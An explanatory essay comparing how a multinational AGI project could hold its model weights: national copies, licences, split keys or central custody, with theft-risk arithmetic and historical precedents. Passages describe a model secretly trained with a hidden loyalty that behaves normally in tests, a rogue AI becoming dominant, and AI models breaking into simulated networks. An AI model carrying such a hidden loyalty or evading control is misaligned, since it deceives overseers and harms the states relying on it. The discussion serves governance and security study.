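# Should an international AGI project share its model weights with member states or hold them centrally?

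## What a joint AGI project must decide about its model weights

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. Several researchers have proposed that a group of countries build it together, in a project their governments fund and oversee, so that no single private company or state has sole control of it. If such a project succeeded, its main product would be a computer file containing the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the file and enough specialised chips could run the model, so the members would have to agree on who gets a copy. Each member could take one home, which would make it harder for one country to seize the technology for itself. Or the project could keep the only copies under guard, which would leave spies fewer places to steal from.

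No joint AGI project had been publicly announced by early December 2026. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French presidency, describes a laboratory that pools public computing capacity and private investment. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the initial funding as more than €1 billion and expects work to start in the second quarter of 2027. The lab will work on frontier models, the most capable of their day, so that Europe relies less on American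 and Chinese suppliers. If it trains one, its founders will have to decide who holds the weights, though on a smaller scale than in a joint AGI project.

### The proposals

For AGI itself there are only proposals. In an early one, *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio called for a network of independent nonprofit labs in several democracies, funded largely by governments, that would develop AI to defend humanity against rogue AI. The labs would share their progress only with one another.

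*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single, highly secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI development. The signatories would ban such development everywhere else and share the benefits among themselves.

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, sketched a more American design in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024, posted in July 2025). The United States would be the main decision-maker in a partnership with its democratic allies and the leading Western AI companies.

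Europe has its own version, named after CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is a blueprint for an institution that its member countries would ultimately control. CFG put the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, so EFAI is starting on a fraction of that.

The most recent proposal is "Intelsat for AGI", from the research organisation Forethought, named after the international body that set up the first global satellite communications network. The plan, set out in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), would give the United States 52% of the votes and require a two-thirds majority for major decisions, including any release of the weights. Its author expects to be "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", and Forethought's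 *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the research as part of a line of work that the organisation does not currently plan to continue.

Most of these texts cover custody in only a few lines. Belfield's paper of about forty pages has two paragraphs on it, and Forethought's main provision takes up one row of a table.

### Why a copy is worth stealing

A large AI model is a very long calculation. It turns its input, such as a question, into numbers, combines those with billions of stored numbers called weights, and turns the result into words or actions. Training usually starts from more or less random weights. The developer runs enormous quantities of data through the model and adjusts the weights a little each time to improve the output, so the weights come to hold what the model has learned.

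Most of what a developer spends goes into producing the weights. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of how the US government would cope with AI-related emergencies, quotes the security researcher Sella Nevo and colleagues, who explain that the weights combine the results of extensive computing, collecting and processing data, and improving algorithms. A thief who gets them can in some cases use the full model "at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it".

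The saving could be very large. Belfield estimated that a frontier training run in 2024 cost $10–100 million counting only the run's share of the hardware, and closer to $1 billion in total. He expected the cost to reach $10–100 billion within a decade if past trends continued, and estimated that building the computing cluster typically costs about ten times as much as the run. The trained model's weights, however, are a small file. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

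A stolen copy is also hard to get back. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and the thief can make more copies and hide them. No inspection can prove that the thief has deleted every copy. Wasil and colleagues write that weights cannot be "unreleased", and that once they have spread, a government has few options beyond coordinating with everyone who has them.

The same goes for copies that a project shares on purpose. A member that leaves the treaty can promise to delete its copy, but the others will have no reliable way to check. A project that starts with central custody can still distribute copies later, but it cannot count on getting them back once it does.

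### What a copy does not supply

Nevo and colleagues had reason to write "in some (though not all) cases", because a file of weights is useless without chips. Belfield points out that using a frontier model on a large scale takes the same kind of advanced chips as training one. A member with a hundred times as many chips as another could run roughly a hundred times as many instances of the same model at once. Chips are also hard to get if the suppliers refuse to sell, since by Belfield's count many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies.

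The weights also don't include what a member would need to train the next model. Belfield lists chips, talent, data and energy as the resources a frontier training run needs, and the developer's staff also know things the weights do not record, such as which methods failed. He expected the decision to move to a new generation to come up every one to two years, so a member with only a copy of the weights would soon have an old model.

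The treaty might forbid member states from catching up with the project by training their own models. Under Forethought's draft, a member could not train a model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations unless the project approved and could oversee the work. A member with its own copy of the weights would therefore still depend on the project for each new model.

This limit weakens as the model improves, though. By definition an AGI can do the work of AI researchers, so a copy could do much of the missing staff's work. In the theft scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, the foreign power uses the stolen system to build more powerful ones. The main obstacle to using an AGI's weights would probably be getting chips and the energy to run them, whereas with an ordinary model a lack of expertise is also a real obstacle.

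### Holding, running, inspecting and stopping

"Sharing the weights" can mean four different powers, and a treaty could give them to different parties.

Anyone with a full copy of the weights and the chips to run them can use the model at any time without asking permission. They can also fine-tune the model, which means giving it a modest amount of extra training that can change what it can and will do. Where bodies outside the project hold the weights, Belfield wanted monitors to check that nobody fine-tunes dangerous capabilities into the model or passes the weights on.

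A member state can use the model without holding its weights by sending requests over a network to machines that the project operates. This is API access, the way most people already use commercial AI. It could deliver most of the economic benefit, although Belfield notes that running the model at several places in the member states might be faster and more efficient. But API access leaves members dependent on the operator, which can read their requests unless some technical protection prevents it, refuse some of them, and cut a member off during a dispute.

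Inspecting the model means testing how it behaves and, where possible, examining the weights themselves. Governments already want some of this power over companies' models. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Belfield expects that independent testers will need structured access to a model "and perhaps the weights themselves". They could work inside the project's building without taking anything away. Members have good reason to insist on inspection, because without it they could not check that the model meets the requirement in Forethought's draft treaty that it not be loyal to any single country or person.

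Members could stop the model with an off switch that disables the project's chips or data centres. Forethought would give the leaders of every founding member access to one. Belfield describes a control that acts earlier, using chips that begin a training run only after all the parties have approved it cryptographically, so each has a veto.

A shutdown switch works only on machines that have it built in. A switch in the project's data centres cannot stop a copy running on a member's own chips, so each national copy is one more working model that the common switch cannot stop. A member that can stop the project but holds no copy can keep the others from using the model against it, but it cannot use the model itself if they shut it out. Governments that say they want "control" of AGI may mean the power to stop it or the power to use it, and the two call for different arrangements.

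### The range of arrangements

Four arrangements cover most of the ground. The host state in the last row is the country where the project's main data centres stand.

| Arrangement | Who holds a usable copy | Who can run the model | Who can inspect it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National copies | Every member | Every member with enough chips | Every member | Each member can stop only its own copy |
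| Licensed copies | The project and approved bodies in member states | Those bodies and the users they serve | The holders; outside inspectors check on them | The project can withdraw a licence, but needs the holder or its government to comply |
| Split key | No member alone; an agreed number together can unlock one | Whoever operates the machines after the members unlock it | Whoever the members agree to admit | Enough members can refuse to unlock it; stopping an unlocked model takes an off switch |
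| Central custody with API access | The project | The project directly, members by request | Whoever the project admits | The project, and in practice the host state |

The proposals do not match the rows exactly. MAGIC is the clearest case of central custody, and its systems would be cut off from outside networks. Hausenloy and colleagues expected its first products to be scientific breakthroughs, which the project would check for safety and then share with all members. For some time, then, members might not run the model even by request. They also allowed for a looser version with fewer than ten coordinated labs, but conceded that this would make security and control harder.

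Bengio is closest to the other end, though this is an inference. He writes about labs that share progress, which could mean methods, results or the weights themselves. But he also says that if one democracy fell, the remaining countries should have "comparable AI power", and they would probably need working models of their own for that. His labs would be independent of governments, so a copy in France would belong to a French nonprofit rather than the French state. The table's first row does not capture that difference.

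Belfield describes two options without choosing between them. The project could give users in member countries API access from the centre, or it could transfer the weights to licensed companies or public agencies, which would adapt the model and offer access in their own countries. In either case, he would put the training cluster in the United States and have the American national security community run its security.

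Forethought proposes that the project's founding members each hold a part of the encrypted weights, if that proves technically feasible. Two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the whole. Countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would instead get cheap, restricted API access.

CFG's blueprint gives member countries ultimate control, suggests tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology, and lists model weights among the assets that security must protect. Members would exercise this control through seats and votes, which is separate from where the weights are stored and who can access them. A vote against the host state matters only while the host state respects it. Forethought proposes both the encryption and the off switches in case the United States "takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI".

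## The case for giving each member state a copy

A member with its own working copy would not have to trust the host state to respect a vote. If relations broke down, the member could keep using the model on its own machines for its economy and defence.

### Balancing a fallen democracy or a rogue AI

Bengio has made the fullest version of this argument, although he wrote about labs rather than states. He first considers a single democracy that controls the most advanced AI and then stops being a democracy. Its new rulers would have a tool for surveillance, policing and war that nobody else could match. He also considers a lab that creates a rogue AI, deliberately or by accident. If that lab were well ahead of all the others, its AI could become the dominant power on the planet.

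Bengio's remedy for both dangers is the network of labs, whose members share their progress so that none gets far ahead. If one country falls, the rest have "comparable AI power" and can hold it in check. If one lab's AI goes rogue, it faces several good AIs that are at least as capable. The labs would keep their work secret from outsiders because he expects people to build rogue AIs from the latest published research, and the defenders need to stay ahead of those AIs.

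Bengio does not discuss giving weights to governments, and part of his reasoning counts against it. He wants the labs to be independent because governments might use AI to dominate other countries or their own political opponents. A defence ministry with its own copy is close to what he hopes to prevent. The case for national copies is therefore an inference from his network. The other countries would need their own models to balance a fallen one, and giving each of them the weights is the simplest way to arrange that.

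The inference is stronger for the risk of a democracy falling than for the risk of a rogue AI. The labs Bengio describes would pursue different approaches, so a flaw in one lab's AI might be absent from the others. National copies of a single model would all start with the same flaws. If the project's developers had missed a dangerous goal in the model, every member would be relying on a model with that goal.

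Giving more states a copy also raises the chance that an authoritarian government will end up with one. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten members has a 2% chance of ceasing to be a democracy over a decade, independently of the others. If only one member has a copy, the chance that it becomes authoritarian is 2%. If all ten have copies, the chance that at least one does is about 18%, but if only one did, it would face nine democracies with the same model.

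That is a good trade only if nine defenders can contain one attacker. They might succeed if the main threat is cyberattacks and AI makes software easier to secure than to break, but they could fail if a single copy can help design a pathogen that spreads before anyone has a vaccine. Bengio's argument depends on the defenders winning, and nobody yet knows whether AGI would favour them.

### Protection against a cut-off

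Even a host state that stays democratic could stop serving its partners. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led proposal co-written by Bengio, describes the risks of relying on another country's AI. The provider can copy sensitive data, degrade or end the service, keep the best capabilities for itself and decide which values to build in. Public services such as tax collection are especially exposed, because citizens cannot opt out of them the way a company can change suppliers.

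The Blueprint is about "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and resources but too little of either to keep up with the United States and China alone. It was written with American and Chinese suppliers in mind, but a joint project's host state could do many of the same things to members who only had API access. Abecassis and colleagues do think a multinational project makes this less likely, because members with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold the technology.

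The United States has shut allies out of a joint project before. Britain and Canada both contributed to the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. British scientists worked at Los Alamos, and Canada supplied uranium and hosted a joint laboratory in Montreal. Roosevelt and Churchill set terms for sharing the work in 1943 and agreed in 1944 that full collaboration should continue after the war. But in 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which cut off nearly all sharing of nuclear weapons information, even with the wartime partners. Britain built its own bomb, which it tested in 1952, and the United States resumed close cooperation in 1958.

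In 1946 Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain despite secret wartime agreements to continue it, which is good evidence that a leader's promise may not bind the next legislature. A public, ratified treaty would probably have held up better, since most of Congress did not know about the agreements. The case is weaker evidence about weights, because the Manhattan Project had no equivalent of a file that a partner could take home and use the same day. The British scientists took home what they knew, but Britain still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. A member with a copy of the weights and enough chips would be far better placed than Britain was.

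Intelsat is a more favourable precedent for sharing. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members had free access to all its inventions and technical data, and could own and operate their own ground stations. The European members had considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology. The United States shared anyway, and started with 60.1% of the votes.

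However, Intelsat owned the satellites, and an American company, COMSAT, managed the system for the first 15 years. Members got technical knowledge and a connection to the shared system, which is closer to sharing research and API access than to giving out copies of the weights. Intelsat also had little access to military technology, because armed forces had their own classified satellites and American export controls made it hard for Intelsat to learn from them. Forethought expects AGI to matter more militarily than satellites did, which could make the United States less willing to share. Forethought suggests that a few founding members might get full access to the technology and later members more limited access.

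### Adapting the model at home

A member with the weights could also retrain the model for its own languages, laws and industries without asking the project. The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organisations, is already trying something similar with models well below AGI. It is trying to build a shared model that each partner can copy and modify.

According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page, each partner keeps its own data and computers, trains the model locally and sends back the changed weights. In return it receives the improved base model and the right to make versions that it fully owns and controls. India's publicly funded BharatGen has joined, and the AI Alliance lists Vietnam's National Innovation Center as engaged in the project. The organisers want the project's design to prevent partners from being cut off. In the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry ·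 Workshop Report*, the project's chief architect, Christopher Nguyễn, says, "You can't participate and then have things yanked from you".

The first results, from sites in India, Australia and the United States, came out in September 2026. When one site lost its connection, another could go on training with the latest update it had, as a member state would hope to do after a cut-off. But differences in computing power caused problems. The Indian site had more than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and took in only a couple of the Australian site's updates. Adapting the model was also difficult. Extra training on culturally specific material changed how the model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use.

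These were small experiments. As of September, the AI Alliance planned to train its first small base model by the end of 2026, and to attempt a frontier-scale one in summer 2027 at the earliest, if it could find the computing power, data and money. Tapestry is also an open project, so it does not have to keep its weights from outsiders. It is a useful test of whether countries can share and adapt a model, but it provides little evidence about whether they would do so with one they thought was dangerous.

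### Checking for hidden loyalties

A member might also want a copy to check the model for a hidden loyalty. Someone at the project, or in the host state's government, could secretly train the model to favour one country or person while behaving normally in tests. The model might then give another member's ministries subtly bad advice, or fail them in a crisis. Having a copy would not be enough to prevent this, because every copy would have the same loyalty and the member would still have to find it.

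In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) write that researchers can develop evaluations and practise red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) through an API, but need the weights for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. They add that such research may not need the latest models. That is true of developing the methods, but a member checking for a hidden loyalty would have to examine the model it was going to use.

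A member state could examine the weights without taking a copy home, by sending inspectors to the project's site. Ho and colleagues recommend a similar approach for a shared safety lab, with limits on what each researcher can see, because people with access might copy the weights or learn how to reproduce the model. On-site inspection would probably be enough, so long as the host could not limit the inspectors' time, tools or computing power.

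It is harder to confirm that the model answering members' requests is the one the inspectors examined. The inspectors could record a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights, and compare it on their next visit. Between visits, members would have to trust that the host's machines were running the right file, unless the hardware could prove it. A member running its own copy would know which file it was using and could study the model for as long as it liked, although no existing method can prove that a model has no hidden loyalty.

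### Chips, successors and the rest

The biggest weakness in the balance-of-power argument is that most members have few chips. Abecassis and colleagues put the United States at about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China at 15% and the European Union at 5%. The American and Chinese figures match those for May 2025 in Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*.

Newer estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), an article on the same research from a Taiwanese news site, puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe's share will still be around 5% in 2031.

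By the Blueprint's figures, an American host could run about fifteen instances of the model for every one the EU could run. By Epoch AI's newer estimate, all the countries outside the United States and China would together have about 18% of the compute and the United States 72%, so it could run four instances for each one of theirs. Those countries might not control all of their 18%, because Epoch also estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, counting chips in any country.

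A copy would be a weak counterweight to an American host, but it could still be a valuable fallback. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's total AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit. Five per cent of that is about 850,000. Depending on how much computing an AGI needed, this might be plenty to keep public services and cyber defences running after a cut-off. Copies would also balance members against one another much better in a partnership of mid-sized countries, whose shares of computing are closer to equal.

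A copy also becomes outdated once the host trains a successor. World AI compute has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, a country that stopped buying chips would lose more than two-thirds of its share within a year. Training its own successor would be expensive. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, though they warn that the figures are rough. With AGI, the gap between the host and a member state could grow even faster, because the host could run many more instances to do AI research.

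National copies would therefore need to come with a rule that every member gets each new model as soon as the project finishes it. The host could break that rule too, but the members would still have the previous model while they decided what to do.

Besides chips, energy, data and expertise, a member would need software to run the model and security good enough to prevent its copy from being stolen. Abecassis and colleagues note that in practice the chips have to be American-produced, so the United States could refuse to replace a member's chips even if it could not take back the weights.

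The Blueprint is mostly about pooling computing power, talent and data. It promises members "guaranteed, cheap access" to the models, but a note leaves the founding members to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally for everyone, release them openly or combine these options. The Blueprint assumes licensing only for illustration. A companion article, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, comes closer to endorsing national copies. It compares training a model to writing a book, and using the model to printing copies. Countries would share the cost of training, then each deploy the model independently for its own citizens and industries. That would put working copies on machines in many countries, and the article does not discuss how to guard them.

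## The case for central custody

If every member state has its own copy of the weights, a thief can target the member with the worst security. A project that keeps the only copies under its own guard prevents this, and it can also monitor how people use the model. The MAGIC proposal takes this reasoning furthest.

### One facility and a ban everywhere else

Hausenloy and colleagues propose that signatories protect the monopoly of MAGIC's single facility by requiring cloud providers to block training runs above a set amount of computing anywhere else. The suggested limit of 10^24 operations was already low when the proposal came out in 2023. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took twenty times as much. The limit would fall as algorithms improved. Signatories would also deny AI chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

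Scientists at the isolated facility would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives, and risk prison if they broke their non-disclosure agreements. The consortium would also vet its research before sharing it with outside scientists, including those in signatory countries, because a technique that improves a small, safe model might also make a large, unsafe one much more capable.

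Members would instead get the project's discoveries and later a share of the wealth from general-purpose systems, if those proved safe enough to build. Hausenloy and colleagues think states would join on these terms even without access to the internal research, since they would also be safer.

They concede that including more countries may weaken security, so they suggest that many states take part in the ban but only a few in the most advanced research. They also concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one centralised lab. Their looser version, in which several labs each set their own scientific direction, would keep some of that variety but be harder to secure.

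The proposal does not address whether governments would agree to the ban. This is a large omission, because securing one set of weights achieves little if a company elsewhere can train an equivalent model.

### The arithmetic of extra holders

Suppose each holder has a chance *p* of losing the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* holders keep them safe is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one loses them is

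1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each holder has a 2% chance of a loss each year, the chance of at least one loss among nine holders is about 17% a year. If each has a 5% chance, it is about 37%. Over ten years at 2% a year, the chance of at least one loss is 18% for a single holder and 84% for nine.

These values of *p* are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Real risks are also correlated. If all nine members ran the same software on the same chips, one flaw could expose every copy, and the chance of at least one loss would be between 2% and 17%. Some members would also be less careful than others. If eight of them had a 1% chance of a loss and the ninth had a 20% chance, the total chance would be 26%, compared with 8% without the ninth. A project that wants to give out copies should therefore worry more about its worst-defended member than about the number of members.

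A single site might also attract more determined thieves, which would raise its own *p*. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one Western project with several competing ones. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, and more money and government help to defend them. But it might provoke more serious attacks, and earlier ones. If it were big enough, it could have more staff and buildings to infiltrate than several smaller projects combined. Forethought thinks the weights would be harder to steal but more attractive to thieves, and cannot tell which effect is larger. It is more confident that centralising would keep the weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the means to mount a serious attack and would have a stronger motive.

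This objection is weaker against central custody than against merging rival projects. A joint project has already put its members' efforts into one model and only has to decide how many copies to make. Each copy contains the full model, so a thief has as much reason to target the smallest member's copy as the project's own. If nine holders each had a 2% chance of theft, a single site would be as risky only if concentrating the weights there raised its chance of theft to about eight times that level.

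### Watching how people use the model

A treaty might forbid members from using the model to design weapons, or require a filter that blocks certain requests. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that inspectors could check such a rule only if they knew about every running copy and could confirm that each had the required oversight. They could not verify compliance if any copy were undeclared.

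Scher and Thiergart find it more promising to keep the weights in a few monitored locations than to spread them more widely and track their use. They rate the feasibility of keeping them in a few locations as medium and expect it to take one to five years. To spread the weights more widely, the developer could encrypt them so that only certain chips can decrypt them, but those chips may not be secure enough. Alternatively, one layer of the model could run in a monitored data centre while the rest ran anywhere, but this would work only if nobody could reproduce that layer.

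Security at those locations would have to protect against insiders, including the developer and the country that runs the data centre. Otherwise the host could copy the weights to a secret site and use them there while inspectors watched the official copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries work together on security, which for a joint project would mean posting people from member states at the site.

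Members with national copies could admit inspectors too, but a government that wanted to break the rules would control the building, the staff and the records. But under central monitoring, whoever checks requests for signs of weapons design can also read what a member's finance ministry has been asking.

### How well anyone can guard the weights

In 2024 the American research institute RAND published a scale of five security levels for model weights. Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs, level 3 criminal gangs and insiders, and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Belfield reported that year that no company met level 3. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that RAND also found companies might be unable to protect their weights from a determined state without government help. A joint project could count on that help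 at one site. If each member held a copy, each would have to provide that help itself, and few have intelligence agencies as capable as the American ones.

Outsiders can't easily tell where the leading developers stand on RAND's scale in late 2026, but the developers have had reason to improve their security. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI also said it had scaled up the testing of its safeguards and security controls.

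The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how quickly AI attackers are improving. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke through in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

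The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. So the result does not show that AI could steal from a site with alert staff. But the median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost only $168, so an attacker could afford to try every member's network many times. One well-staffed site has a better chance of keeping up with repeated attacks than nine sites of varying quality.

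MAGIC's isolated facility would be even harder to attack over a network, but members could not send requests to it. A project that offered API access would have to open a connection, but could limit how much data went out. Suppose ten million people each received 10,000 characters of text a day, or about 100 gigabytes. A thief who hid stolen weights in 1% of that traffic would need 2,000 days to extract a two-terabyte model. The limit would have to be much higher if the model also produced video, and it would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a portable drive.

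### Two spies

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had become a British subject, came to the United States in 1943 with the British mission to the Manhattan Project and worked at Los Alamos from 1944. He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design.

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that secrets can be kept, because the US military concealed the project's nature from 1942 to 1946 even though 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The military did hide it from the public, but the Soviet Union found out.

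The Fuchs case is slight evidence against joint projects, since the Americans relied on British vetting and he would probably not have been at Los Alamos otherwise. But two Americans there, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, also spied for the Soviet Union, so a purely national project would have leaked too. Because Fuchs stole from the central site, his case shows that central custody can fail and is not evidence against giving members copies.

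The A. Q. Khan case is better evidence against sharing. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up Urenco under a 1970 treaty to enrich uranium for power stations. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor, and in 1974 he saw German centrifuge designs at the Dutch plant because he was helping to translate them. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975, taking designs and the names of suppliers. He helped build Pakistan's enrichment programme, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

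Germany had shared its centrifuge designs with its Dutch partner in Urenco, and A. Q. Khan stole them while working for that partner's subcontractor. A careless member state might lose a copy of the weights in much the same way. But the theft is also some evidence against joint projects in general. Urenco's partners had to exchange designs to work together, and an AGI project's staff would likewise learn its methods even if the weights never left the central site. Pakistan still needed years of engineering to use what Khan stole, whereas someone who stole an AGI's weights would mainly need chips to run them.

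### Seizure by the host

Guards can protect a site from outsiders, but not from the host state's police and army. If the host took the only copy, the other members would have no model with which to provide the counterbalance Bengio wanted.

Hausenloy and colleagues would put MAGIC in a neutral, secure place. They give Singapore as an example because of its technical expertise, stable politics and good relations with both the United States and China. A small host would find it harder than the United States would to defy the other members, but it might be unable to protect the site if a great power decided to take it.

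Electricity is a more basic problem. Belfield expected that the largest training run possible in 2030 would need a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts. All of Singapore uses between 6 and 7 gigawatts on average. The project could train elsewhere and keep only the finished weights on neutral ground, but then the country with the training site would have the model first. Belfield and Forethought both expect the United States to lead the projects they describe, so those projects could not use a neutral location.

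Forethought compared a single Western AGI project with several and tentatively concluded against centralising, because it would concentrate power. It asked what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had "huge amounts of power". Its later plan for an international project includes off switches and a split key to guard against seizure. Without such protections, members who accept central custody are mostly trusting the host.

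### How long secrecy would last

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and their models are not far behind the best closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days open models take to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the general gap at about four months in September.

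The gap seems longer in cyber capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months for two models from the first half of 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for a newer model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

If these gaps held for AGI, a project that only locked up its weights would keep the technology to itself for about three to seven months. It might be longer, since the estimates compare publicly available models and a project could keep its best model secret for some time. Even a few months could be valuable. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare before attackers get the same capabilities without safeguards, and an AGI that could do AI research might use those months to extend the project's lead.

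To delay the spread of AGI by years, the project would need a limit on training elsewhere, which MAGIC and Forethought both propose. Three Chinese companies, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, developed most of the open models in these comparisons, so a limit that China rejected would do little to widen the gap.

A short gap also weakens the case for national copies. If anyone could download a similar model a few months later, a member that the host cut off could soon get a replacement.

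### Sharing the benefits without the weights

It would be hard to persuade members to accept central custody if they paid for the model and got little from it. CFG's blueprint for a European CERN for AI addresses this by making access depend on how dangerous a model is (see "Model access and distribution"). The institution would begin by publishing its weights. If a model were too risky for that, qualified firms could license the weights in return for funding research programmes, and build their own products on them. If a model raised extreme security concerns, the institution would run it centrally and sell access itself. CFG thinks the revenue could exceed what the programmes need, which would create new ways to share benefits among members.

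An AGI would presumably fall into the last group. CFG's default, however, is to license models rather than serve them, with central custody only when the danger requires it. That order is sensible for a project whose early models are ordinary, as long as the project decides whether to license each new model before any copies leave.

The blueprint also divides members into tiers. Full members would pay substantially more, vote, and have access to models in the upper security tier. Partial members would get cloud-based products and could join less sensitive research. A member that shared technology without permission could lose access or be expelled.

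For a country with few chips, API access might be more useful than a copy of the weights. The country's own hardware would limit how much it could use a copy, whereas a treaty could entitle each member to a fixed share of the project's computing power. The project could also let several companies adapt the model and compete to sell access to it, which Forethought suggests as a way to make a single project less of a monopoly. But members would still depend on the operator to keep these promises.

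Running the model in more than one country would reduce that dependence. *CERN for AI*, an earlier CFG report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, recommends one to five computing hubs, separate from the institution's main research site. If the project served the model from hubs in several member states, no single government could cut everyone off. But each hub would need a usable copy of the weights, so each would be another place to steal them from.

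## Licensed copies, split keys and off switches as compromises

Several designs try to put the model within reach of many countries while limiting what any one of them can do with it.

### Licensed copies

Belfield describes two options, giving members API access from the centre or sending the weights to licensed bodies in member countries. API access carries less risk of theft and misuse. He compares licensing to the trade in nuclear fuel, in which a central plant enriches uranium to the low level that power stations need and ships it to reactors in many countries. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody diverts the fuel, or the plutonium that forms in it. An international AI agency would likewise oversee the project, the transfer of the weights and the licensed bodies.

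The comparison with nuclear fuel fails because a reactor uses up its fuel, so an operator that breaks the rules will eventually need more from the supplier. Inspectors can also weigh the fuel to check whether any is missing. A file of model weights never runs out, and a licensed body that secretly copied it would still have the original to show inspectors. Low-enriched uranium also needs much more enrichment before anyone can make a bomb from it, whereas a stolen AGI would be dangerous as it is.

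The project would still have some leverage over licensed bodies, because it could refuse them the next model. Belfield expects a new generation every one to two years, about as often as a typical power reactor needs new fuel. But unlike a reactor, which shuts down without new fuel, a company with an AGI could keep using it without an upgrade.

Special chips could make a licensed copy harder to duplicate by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read. Before releasing the decryption key, the project would require a signed record from each chip of the software it was running. Nvidia already sells AI chips with this feature, which it calls confidential computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries could use it to test each other's models, since only code that both sides had approved would run. However, they doubt that existing chips are secure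 against attacks by well-resourced states.

A member state's government could be that kind of attacker, with the machines on its own territory and plenty of time to take them apart. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors with similar protection. Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger design, which puts a secure processor beside the AI chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Even with this design, one break-in would defeat the protection, because the thief could run the extracted weights on ordinary chips.

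### How a split key works

Forethought's plan, written by the philosopher Will MacAskill, requires two-thirds of the founders to agree before the weights can be decrypted. A footnote to the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests using a method called Shamir's secret sharing.

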